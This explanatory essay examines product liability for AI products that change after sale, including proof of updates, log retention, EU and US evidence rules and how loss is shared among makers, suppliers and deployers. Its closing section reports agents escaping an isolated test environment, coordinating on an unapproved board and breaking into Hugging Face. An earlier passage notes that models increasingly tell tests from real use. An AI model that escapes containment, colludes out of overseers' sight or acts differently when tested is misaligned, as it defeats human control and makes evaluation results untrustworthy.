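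There is little evidence on how often the defense succeeds. Burton's judgment discusses the Dutch and Australian cases in which it succeeded, the German bottle case in which it failed, and an English case in which the judge said he would have rejected it. Burton rejected it too. Two successes in five cases don't give a reliable success rate, particularly since the lawyers had selected earlier cases relevant to their dispute. The list also omits claims that settled and claims that victims never brought because they expected the defense to succeed. Izquierdo Grau expects the defense to remain useful mainly for medicines and food and to be extremely difficult to apply to AI, but no court has yet tested that prediction under the revised Directive.

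## Proving what changed and that it caused the harm

A family with a good answer to every legal question so far can still lose if it can't prove what happened. Article 10(1) of the European Union's revised Directive requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a product that changes, this means finding out which version was running, what its sensors detected, and whether another version would have behaved differently. The maker holds much of this evidence, and a neighbor may have the rest.

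### Identifying the version

In Case A, the software version should be easy to identify. The maker's servers show when it offered the update of 10 May 2028, and the mower's update history shows when the mower installed it. An investigator needs both, because a mower that was offline throughout May may still have had the old software on the day of the accident.

A version number is less informative if the product learns or depends on a remote model. Qin and colleagues point out that a version tag or a hash (a digital fingerprint of the model file) becomes outdated as soon as a robot learns something in the field. Testing the robot may not reveal which model it was using either, because a test can detect a substituted model only if that model behaves differently on the test. In the researchers' experiments, a set of governance tests could not distinguish two leading models.

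One proposal is to give each robot a signed record of what its operator has authorized it to do, with a log of every later change. Its proponents disclose that they built such a system. The record would help show when a robot learned something and under whose authority. But it is designed not to depend on the model's internal values, so an investigator would still need a saved copy of those values to reproduce the behavior.

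### Recovering the logs and inputs

The investigator next needs the camera images, sensor readings and learned settings from the moments before the injury. A machine with little memory may overwrite them within hours. If the owner keeps using the mower, it keeps learning, and its settings soon differ from those on the day of the accident. The safest course is to switch the mower off and keep it offline until an expert has copied its memory.

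In *Benavides*, Tesla said it did not have the detailed data the car recorded around the time of the crash, according to The Washington Post. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. A family that could not afford such a specialist might have had to accept Tesla's claim that it did not have the data.

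### Rerunning the event

An expert who has the software and the inputs can feed the same images to the old and new versions and see which one stops the mower. One run of each is rarely enough, because many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Chatbots choose words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences on a server can change an answer. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers.

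The expert therefore has to compare failure rates. Suppose the old mower software fails to stop in 4 of 200 runs (2%) and the new software in 50 of 200 (25%). If the update prevented none of the old failures, 4 of the 50 failures would have happened anyway and the update caused the other 46. The chance that this accident would not have happened without the update is 46/50, or 92%. If the old software had failed in 30 runs (15%), the chance would be only 20/50, or 40%.

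American civil juries decide whether a fact is more likely than not. To meet that standard on these figures alone, the family has to show that the new version fails more than twice as often as the old one. German judges normally have to be fully convinced, which is a higher standard. The family doesn't need this comparison if it argues that both versions were unsafe.

Replaying recorded images also stops working once the old version would have moved differently. If it would have slowed down two meters earlier, its camera would have captured different images from then on, and nobody has those images. The expert then has to simulate the rest of the event or rebuild the scene in a garden.

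A rerun is impossible if the old version no longer exists. The sycophantic GPT-4o was live for only a few days, so an outsider could test it only if OpenAI had kept a copy and gave them access. A rerun can also mislead when the product is one of the most capable general-purpose models, though this is unlikely to matter for a mower. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. An agent that deleted someone's files in real use might therefore behave well when an expert recreates the task.

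### Ruling out other causes

Even if the rerun shows a difference, something else may have caused the accident. A wet leaf may have covered the camera, the blade brake may have worn out, or the owner may have taped over a sensor. The mower itself is the best evidence on these points, so repairing it before the inspection can damage the case as badly as losing a log.

Causes that change together are harder to separate. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a hypothetical program that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist center. A firmware upgrade on the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the provider retrains the program on newer cases. To find out which change altered a recommendation, an expert would have to run both versions of the program on scans from before and after the upgrade. The full comparison takes four sets of tests and is possible only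 if someone kept the old program and the old scans.

### Updates whose effects users cannot see

The same example illustrates update opacity, in which users can't tell why a system's output has changed. After the program is updated, its overall accuracy improves slightly and stays within the limits the provider set. But it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change more often. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the change fails to transfer a patient who needs it, and the patient deteriorates.

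The provider can show that the program stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the program, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. The patient's lawyer can't establish when the change began through a witness who never noticed it.

Ferrario and Hatherley identify three causes of update opacity. Nobody may have kept the relevant logs or versions, the information may exist where the user can't reach it in time, or it may be too technical to use. A court can order a company to hand over information the user couldn't reach, and an expert can explain technical material, but neither can recover logs or versions that nobody kept.

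Their remedy is a rule for deciding which updates to announce. The provider measures a system's important properties when it first goes into use, measures them again after every update, and tells users if the difference from the first measurement exceeds a set threshold. Suppose the mower originally stops for 99% of child-sized dummies and the threshold is 3 percentage points. One update lowers the figure to 97.5% and the next to 95.5%. Neither drop exceeds 3 points, but together they total 3.5, so the maker has to announce the second update.

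The rule's main strength is that it compares each version with the first, so small changes can't accumulate unnoticed. But it detects only changes in what the provider measures. A hospital program could start treating patients over 75 differently and still pass if nobody measured results by age. The researchers have not tested the rule in practice, but the measurements it requires would be excellent evidence in a lawsuit.

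### Records that makers must keep

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. It also exempted machinery from the Act's direct duties. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation.

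| Product | What the maker must record | Minimum retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI used for purposes such as recruitment | Events during operation | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Events during operation | Six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Safety software uploaded after sale, and interventions in it | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
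| Machinery that learns | Data on the decisions of its safety software | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery with high-risk AI | The matching requirements still to come | Not yet set | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

A provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the AI Act's duties for that kind of system take effect can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A scan-reading program that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without the logs the Act requires.

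The Machinery Regulation already covers a mower sold on 1 March 2027. The regulation excludes some household appliances, but the Commission's guide to the previous machinery law treated electric garden tools as machinery. The mower must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time. If the mower recorded a safety decision on 3 November 2028, the maker could delete that data a year later, although the family normally has three years to sue. The family should therefore write to the maker as soon as possible and ask it to keep the data.

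Makers must also keep the source code of safety software for at least ten years and give it to the authorities on request, as the automation company Festo's *Why the Regulation Matters* explains. This requirement is unlikely to preserve what the mower learned, because the Regulation defines source code as the installed version of the software in a programming language that people can understand. A table of learned values hardly fits that definition.

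Carmakers follow separate rules. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers the approval of vehicles with regard to software updates and the systems that manage them. It also provides for an identification number that an inspector can read electronically from the car. A guide from the testing company UL, *software update management systems according unece r156*, gives the example of steering software. The software's number starts with "RX79", after the UN regulation on steering, and ends with the maker's code for the version.

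UL recommends a different number for every version, but the regulation requires a new one only if a change needs new or extended approval. A car could keep its old number after an update that made it brake slightly later but didn't need approval, so an investigator would also need the maker's internal update records. The United States does not apply the regulation.

### Getting the evidence from the maker in the EU

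Under Article 9 of the revised Directive, the family can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, and disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Recital 42 in the Directive's preamble extends this to documents the maker has to create from its existing records. A judge could order a dated list of every change to the mower's stopping threshold instead of accepting a million lines of raw logs.

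The maker can't refuse to disclose evidence just because its learning rule is a trade secret. The judge can restrict who sees the documents, limit attendance at hearings or allow redacted copies. Article 9 covers any relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it should also cover the maker's logs, even if the maker argues that the Machinery Regulation requires them only for inspection by the authorities.

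Article 9 requires disclosure only once the family has sued, and by then the mower may have overwritten its old settings as it learned. The duty also binds only the defendant, not the neighbor who owns the mower or any other company that runs the remote model. Recital 43 leaves evidence from third parties and disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. Before suing in Germany, for example, a family can ask a court to appoint an expert to examine evidence.

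### When an EU court presumes a defect or causation

Under Article 10(2), the court presumes that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Recital 46 includes products that lack legally required logging equipment.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

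None of these presumptions clearly covers a maker that installed the logging equipment and then lost the data. The maker broke no rule about equipment and can't disclose data that no longer exists. The Directive leaves penalties to national law, and German courts can hold the loss of evidence against a party that destroyed it. The third presumption is also narrower than it looks, because the recital refers to cases where nobody disputes the defect, and a mower maker will dispute it by arguing that no sensor detects everything.

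Under Article 10(3), once a claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect. For example, a blade injury is typical of a mower that fails to stop.

Article 10(4) contains the most important presumption for AI. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. Recital 48 lists machine learning as one source of such difficulty. The family has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the AI works.

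The presumption's effect depends on the country's ordinary standard of proof. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the mower was defective. The family would lose under the ordinary German standard, but 60% should count as "likely", so the presumption would help. An Irish judge already asks only what is more probable than not, so the family could win there without the presumption.

The early mower, sold on 1 December 2026, falls under the 1985 Directive, which has no such presumptions. But in a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, though it rejected automatic presumptions.

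### Whether this reverses the burden of proof

Manufacturers can object that Article 10(4) comes close to making them prove their innocence. Almost any claim about an AI product involves machine learning, so the requirement that proof be excessively difficult may exclude few claimants. Once the presumption applies, the manufacturer has to disprove a defect in a system that its own engineers may not fully understand. This is harder under German procedural law, which normally requires a party rebutting a legal presumption to prove the opposite, not just raise doubt.

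The family must first show that a defect or causation is likely, and Article 10(5) lets the maker rebut every presumption. Recital 48 states that the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof. The maker can also dispute that the case is excessively difficult to prove. A maker that kept its logs and old versions can rerun the event and may be able to show that the mower would have stopped.

The objection seems overstated for a company that designed the mower and decided what to record. It is stronger for a small manufacturer that rents an AI model that its supplier has since retired. That manufacturer may be no better able than the family to reconstruct the accident, yet a court that finds that a defect is likely would still hold the manufacturer liable.

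### Discovery and lost evidence in the US

American plaintiffs can usually obtain more evidence than European ones. In discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, each side can demand documents, inspect products and question witnesses under oath. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the case, but a plaintiff does not first have to produce evidence that the claim is plausible. The family can also subpoena third parties, including the neighbor who owns the mower and the company that runs its remote model.

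Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Judges can also order them to preserve it. In May 2025, a federal judge in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic data and nothing can replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the data. Routine overwriting before anyone expected a lawsuit leads to no penalty. State courts have their own rules, and Iowa's generally let a jury infer that lost data was unfavorable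 only if someone destroyed it intentionally.

### When a malfunction points to a defect

Section 3 of the Third Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect present at the time of sale. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on a refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants blamed the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had offered evidence ruling out the stove.

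The rule can help when software leaves no trace of a fault. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim over a Toyota Camry's alleged sudden acceleration to proceed, although the plaintiff's experts could not identify the precise software error. But the rule lets a court infer that the defect existed at the time of sale, which is a problem for products that change later. If a mower worked safely for 14 months and failed after an update, that suggests that the update introduced the defect. The family in Case A would need to persuade the court that the update was itself a product, or else prove negligence.

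### The learning mower with and without its saved settings

Suppose the accident in Case B happens on 3 November 2028, and the maker's server holds a copy of the mower's settings from that morning. The copy shows that the stopping threshold had risen from 5 to 25 centimeters. An expert loads the copy into an identical mower and sends it toward a model of a child's hand 8 centimeters high. The mower fails to stop in 97 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 on the factory settings.

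In the EU, the family should win unless the maker proves a defense. In Iowa, the family also has to prove a reasonable alternative design, so the expert repeats the test with a limit on learning. If the mower stops and the limit was worth its cost, the family will probably win there too. The saved settings could also have helped the maker. If the threshold had still been 5 centimeters, learning would not explain the accident, and the family would have to look for another cause.

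Suppose no copy exists because the neighbor reset the mower that evening. The neighbor remembers overriding it about 40 times. An expert uses the learning rule the maker disclosed to simulate 40 overrides in each of 100 virtual gardens, and in 70 of them the mower stops detecting the hand.

| What happened to the settings | EU | Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| The maker saved them | The family wins unless the maker proves a defense | The family probably wins if the limit was worth its cost |
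| The neighbor erased them | The family probably wins, because the simulation makes a defect and causation likely | Uncertain; the jury has to accept the simulation and the alternative design |
| The mower never had the required logging equipment | The court presumes a defect, and the maker has to rebut it | The EU logging rule does not apply, so the family needs the simulation |
| The maker deleted them to defeat the claim | National law decides the penalty, and the family can still rely on the simulation | The jury may infer that they were unfavorable to the maker |

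The Iowa maker's best argument in the second row is that the 70 virtual gardens differ from the real one, and that a leaf on the camera would explain the accident just as well. The malfunction rule helps little against this argument, because the mower was 20 months old and its owner's overrides had changed how it behaved. The maker could argue the same in Germany, but if the judge still thought learning was the likely cause, the maker would have to prove that it wasn't.

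## Dividing the loss among suppliers, deployers and users

Once the family has proved that a defective mower injured the child, several companies may owe the family the same €300,000. Article 12(1) of the European Union's revised Directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect the whole sum from any one of them, but only once. If one company is bankrupt, the others bear its share. National law mostly determines how the companies divide the loss among themselves.

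### The maker and the supplier of its AI model

The maker of the finished product is usually the easiest company to sue. Article 8(1) makes it liable for defective components as well as for its own mistakes, if it controlled how the components were integrated. Suppose the mower's maker rents its obstacle-recognition model from another company, and the model starts failing to detect children. The maker owes the family €300,000 even if it could not inspect the model.

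The supplier can owe the same €300,000, as the manufacturer of a component that made the mower defective. It has a defense under Article 11(1)(f) if the defect comes from the mower's design or from instructions the mower maker gave it. If the supplier's documentation warned that the model often misses objects less than 10 centimeters high, and the mower maker still relied on the model to detect hands, the supplier can blame the design. It can hardly do so if it promised that the model would detect smaller objects and then replaced it overnight with a worse one.

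Suppliers of general-purpose models will say they never designed them for lawnmowers. Hacker and Holweg largely accept this argument in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would not hold a supplier liable for risks that come solely from how a customer applies the model, unless, for example, the supplier failed to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. Exempting a supplier that has published those limitations seems fair, but less so if it advertises its model to robot makers.

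If the owner connects a navigation app that the mower's maker never approved, the family can sue the app's maker because the app is itself a product. The mower's maker is not liable for the app as a component, but it should have designed the mower to handle foreseeable connections.

### Importers, own-brand sellers and online shops

A family in Munich may find it hard to enforce a judgment against a maker outside the EU, so it can also sue the importer and the maker's authorized representative in the EU. If there is neither, it can sue a fulfillment company that did at least two of storing, packaging, addressing and dispatching the mower. A shop is liable only if none of these companies can be identified and the shop fails to name one of them or its own supplier within a month of the family's request. The same rule covers an online marketplace that leads the average consumer to think it is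 the seller.

A shop that puts its own name on the mower counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this also applies to businesses that sell an AI agent under their own brand.

These rules are easier to apply to physical goods than to cloud services. An American company that serves a model to European mowers from its own computers may have no importer. But the EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorized representative, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The revised Directive defines an authorized representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for a manufacturer on specified tasks. The representative could arguably owe the €300,000 if the model was defective, so a firm that does this work for an annual fee should check whether its insurance covers this.

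In much of the world, the liability of foreign suppliers is less settled. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

### When a business that changes a product becomes its manufacturer

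Under Article 8(2) of the Directive, a business becomes the manufacturer of someone else's product if it substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. The garden-service company in Case D retrained the mower without the maker's consent, so it acted outside the maker's control. Whether it put the mower into service is less clear, because the Directive limits that term to products that were not on the market before. The sensible reading is that the modified mower is a new product, and Recital 39 in the Directive's preamble supports this.

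An owner who retrains a mower for a private garden isn't acting commercially and doesn't become a manufacturer. Neither does a mechanic who only repairs it.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, but it allocates regulatory duties rather than damages. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

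General-purpose models have a separate threshold. In the Commission's view, a business that modifies one becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If training took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴, and a hospital that adapted the model with 10²¹ calculations would use a thousandth of that. According to the law firm Freshfields, a business that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

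The threshold is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Hacker and Holweg would therefore keep the threshold but add a structured check of what could go wrong. A court deciding who pays for an injury does not have to use the threshold, since the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act and do not bind courts even when they interpret that Act.

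Hacker and Holweg also want the AI Act and the revised Directive to use the same concept of substantial modification, so that a new provider under the Act would also be a new manufacturer under the Directive if it met the other conditions of Article 8(2). Companies would then not have to assess the same change twice. But Article 8(2) also requires the change to have been outside the original maker's control, and the AI Act does not.

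When the maker supplies the tools for changing its product, the provider under the AI Act and the manufacturer liable for injuries may be different parties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a personnel department that uses the vendor's settings page to change how a recruitment program scores candidates. If a hospital used such a page to make a substantial change to a patient monitor's alarm thresholds, the hospital could become the provider under the AI Act. But the vendor arguably consented to the change by supplying the settings page, so it would remain the manufacturer that an injured patient can sue.

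### Fine-tuning, system prompts and stored memory

Businesses usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples) or by writing a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). Some products also store information they gather about each user.

| Change | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a general-purpose model | Manufacturer under Article 8(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
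| Fine-tuning | Yes, if the change is substantial | Only above a third of the original computing | Yes, if the change is substantial, the maker did not consent and commercial supply or use follows |
| System prompt | Usually not, unless it creates a serious new risk or purpose | No, since it involves no training | The same conditions as for fine-tuning, but harder to meet |
| Memory from a person's own use | No | No | No |

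Many businesses that fine-tune a model are manufacturers even without Article 8(2). Cursor, for example, develops and sells its coding assistant, so it is the manufacturer of that product regardless of how much it changed the underlying Kimi model.

System prompts are harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg treat most of them as insubstantial modifications because the model itself stays the same, with exceptions such as an instruction to produce hate speech. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might choose prompts over fine-tuning to avoid making a substantial modification, even if both have the same effect. A court should therefore judge a prompt by its effect. In July 2025, xAI blamed new instructions, not the underlying model, after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages.

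*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the AI Act does not clearly define what a model is, which leaves it uncertain whether anyone is responsible for certain modified versions. Schnurr, writing in June 2026 before the Commission had issued its guidelines on borderline changes, suggested that they include lists of changes that do and do not count.

A person whose conversations fill a chatbot's memory doesn't supply the chatbot to anyone, so they can't be its manufacturer. The company that designed the memory remains responsible for how that memory changes the product. A business that loads a chatbot with its own material and offers it to the public does supply it. Hacker and Holweg would usually consider that modification insubstantial too, but not if the chatbot impersonates a doctor without safeguards.

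### Deployers that leave the product unchanged

Article 8 does not list deployers that use a product as supplied, so an injured person has to sue the deployer under national law and usually has to prove carelessness. For example, a park that runs an unmodified mower among picnicking families could be careless even if the mower is not defective.

Such a claim will often depend on what the deployer knew. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it knew about them and did nothing. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to businesses that deploy or customize AI models. A park manager who had heard that the mower nearly hit a toddler on Monday would have little excuse for running it on Tuesday. Hacker and Holweg also expect judges to use the AI Act's rules as a guide to reasonable care. In Germany, breaching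 a law that protects individuals can itself support a claim.

A deployer may also be the only careless party. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that looks up its answers in a company's documents. The documents are out of date, and a worker gets hurt. The model worked as intended, so the company that chose the documents should pay. (If the worker is its own employee, the country's workplace accident insurance may replace a lawsuit.)

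The right defendant is much harder to identify when products depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterward. The second program raises the alarm sooner for patients whom the first has rated high-risk. An update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but changes the meaning of its scores, and the unchanged second program starts to miss patients who are getting worse.

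The first program's maker will say that its product improved, and the second's will say that its product stayed the same. The patient's best claim under the revised Directive is probably against the second maker, because a court must consider how other products used with the alarm could foreseeably affect it, and the alarm could check whether its inputs have changed. The hospital, which connected the two programs, may also have been careless if it did not test them together after the update.

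### What the garden-service company and the maker owe

In Case D, the result depends on what made the mower dangerous and on whether the retraining was a substantial modification.

| Cause of the danger | Garden-service company | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial retraining alone | €300,000 | Nothing, if it proves the later-defect defense |
| A substantial retraining and a defect in the original software | Up to €300,000 | Up to €300,000 |
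| A blade guard that was badly made in the factory | Nothing, if it proves that the retraining did not affect the guard | €300,000 |
| A retraining that was not substantial | €300,000, but only if it was careless | Nothing, if it proves the later-defect defense |

The worst finding for the family would be that the retraining was not substantial, because the family would then have no strict liability claim based on it. A court might find this, because the garden-service company can argue that restoring the old software would make the mower safe without any new protective measures. A careful lawyer would therefore also sue the company for negligence and argue that the maker should have prevented outsiders from retraining the mower.

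If both companies are liable, they will argue about their shares. Hacker and Holweg would compare the original product with the modified version. If the original does not produce the harmful result in a statistically significant number of tests, the business that modified it would pay for the whole loss. If both companies contributed to the harm, both would be liable.

Suppose an expert puts a model hand in front of the mower 1,000 times with each version of the software. The original software misses it 20 times and the retrained software misses it 250 times. If the retraining prevented none of the original failures, 20 of the 250 failures (8%) would have happened with the original software too. A court that divided the loss on that basis would assign €24,000 to the maker and €276,000 to the garden-service company.

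Statistical significance is a weak test of whether the maker should pay at all, because it depends on the number of runs. One failure in 50 runs proves little and 20 in 1,000 are hard to dismiss as chance, though the failure rate is 2% in both. The court should ask whether a mower that fails to detect a hand 2% of the time was defective before anyone retrained it. If it wasn't, the garden-service company owes the full €300,000. The expert also has to test the version that was running on the day of the accident, since, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes, results for one saved version of a model do not describe the next one.

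### Claims between companies and contract terms

If the family collects the whole €300,000 from the maker, Article 14 lets the maker claim from the other liable companies under national law. With the shares above, it could recover €276,000 from the garden-service company. If that company is bankrupt, the maker bears the loss.

Companies can agree in advance on which of them will ultimately pay. A large mower maker might require its model supplier to reimburse any damages it pays for harm caused by the model, but a powerful supplier might refuse. Article 12(2) allows small software firms to negotiate contracts in which the maker waives its right to claim from them. Under the EU's general definition, a small firm has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies.

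Suppose a 40-person startup supplied the mower's defective obstacle-recognition software under such a waiver. If the family sues the maker, the maker pays €300,000 and can't recover any of it from the startup. But the waiver doesn't bind the family, which can still sue the startup for the full amount. The startup would then have to claim the money back from the maker.

The firm's size is measured as of when it placed the component on the market. If the startup has grown to 400 people by 2029 and replaces its model, the maker could argue that the replacement is a new component from a company that is no longer small. The Directive does not settle this. It also doesn't expressly forbid waivers for larger suppliers, so their validity depends on national law.

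Article 15 bars contract terms that reduce what an injured person receives under the Directive, and national laws can't cap the amount either. A clause in the mower's app limiting the maker's liability to the purchase price would have no effect on a claim by the owner or the child.

Contract terms still matter for purely financial losses, to which Article 15 does not apply. According to ActuIA, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will have to bear any resulting losses.

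### A safety update that the owner did not install

Suppose the maker offered an update that would have prevented the accident, and the owner ignored it for two months. The maker will first argue that it owes nothing because installation was up to the owner, but that argument is much weaker if the mower already had the flaw when it was sold.

If the maker is liable, the amount depends on who was hurt, because Article 13(2) allows a court to reduce or refuse the award if the injured person was partly at fault. An injured owner who was 25% at fault might receive €225,000 instead of €300,000. The same rule applies if someone the owner is responsible for was at fault, such as an employee whose job was to install updates.

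The neighbor's child would still receive €300,000. Under Article 13(1), the fault of a third party does not reduce what the maker owes. In the child's claim, the owner is a third party, as is a hacker who exploits a flaw in the mower. The maker may be able to recover €75,000 from the owner under national law, but it bears the risk that the owner can't pay.

The Directive gives no method for calculating a figure such as 25%. A judge would probably consider how clearly the maker described the danger, how long the owner waited and how much trouble the update was to install. An owner who had read about the dangerous update in Case A would have had some reason to hesitate before installing another, especially if the notice mentioned only "improvements".

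### Alterations, components and shared fault in the US

American courts disagree about how far a manufacturer must anticipate changes by its customers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a molding machine, and a worker's hand was caught inside. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, despite evidence that it knew about the hole. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn of the danger of such changes. An Ohio court went further in a 1995 case that Hacker and Holweg cite, holding that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect.

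In Case D, a New York court might require the maker to provide a warning but not to build a mower that nobody could retrain. An Ohio court would be more willing to ask why the maker hadn't locked the software.

Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. A company that only sells access to a sound general-purpose model should therefore usually not be liable. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway let a claim against Google go forward because the plaintiff had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the chatbot app. The case settled before that claim was tried.

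U.S. law differs most from European law in how defendants share the loss. Many states have limited joint and several liability, so a plaintiff may have to collect each defendant's share separately. In *Benavides*, the verdict made Tesla liable for only its 33% share of about $129 million in compensation. Under the revised Directive, Tesla, if liable, would have owed the victims full compensation, whatever the driver's share of the blame.

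Iowa has a mixed rule. A defendant with less than half of the fault pays only its own share. A defendant with half or more may also have to pay the other defendants' shares, but only for economic losses such as medical bills and lost income. Suppose €200,000 of the child's loss is economic and €100,000 is for pain and suffering, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on the garden-service company and 40% on the maker. The company could have to pay up to €260,000, which is its own share of €180,000 plus the maker's €80,000 share of the economic loss. The maker would owe only its own share of €120,000.

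| | Most the family can collect in Iowa | Most the family can collect in the EU if both are liable |
|---|---|---|
| From the garden-service company | €260,000 (all of the economic loss and 60% of the rest) | €300,000 |
| From the maker | €120,000 | €300,000 |
| In total, if the garden-service company is bankrupt | €120,000 | €300,000 |

The EU column assumes that national law compensates the pain and suffering in full. Iowa also reduces the award if the victim was partly at fault, and bars it if the victim's fault exceeds that of all the defendants combined. An Iowa jury can assign a share of the fault to the mower's owner if the owner is a party to the case or has settled, which could reduce what the companies owe the child. American law traditionally lets the family sue the shop under strict liability as well, but Iowa largely protects shops unless the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond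 the reach of Iowa's courts.

### The British rule that the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 applies to vehicles that the government recognizes as able to drive themselves. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer compensates the victims, who don't have to prove a defect or show which software version was running. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, including the maker. The Act covers road vehicles, so it would not help a child hurt by a mower in a garden.

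Under an exception in the Act, a policy can exclude or limit payment for the insured person's own injuries if the accident directly resulted from their failure to install a software update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe without it. The exception also covers accidents that directly resulted from software changes the policy prohibits.

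Suppose a self-driving car causes a £300,000 injury after its owner has ignored such an update. If the owner is the victim, the insurer may owe nothing, whereas a court applying the revised Directive might reduce the award by only a quarter. If the victim is a child crossing the road, the insurer pays the full £300,000 and may be able to recover it from the owner. If a bad update caused the accident, British makers can still raise the later-defect defense against the insurer's claim. The child keeps the money even if that defense succeeds.

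## Weighing proposals to replace or extend the present rules

Under the British rule for self-driving vehicles, an insurer pays the victim first and argues with the maker about the software later. Several proposals would apply the same idea to other AI systems, so that a victim's payment no longer depends on what went wrong with the product or when. Scholars and legislators have made such proposals for years, but an attack in July 2026 made them more urgent.

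### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Porcaro (2026) notes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that the known theft was fairly harmless, since the agents took answers to a hacking test. But OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

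The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in product liability law, which covers products that someone has supplied. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, and nobody had bought them. Under the EU's revised Directive, a maker has a defense if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and a company like Hugging Face can't claim under it anyway. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. In it, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, yet leave nobody liable under existing law.

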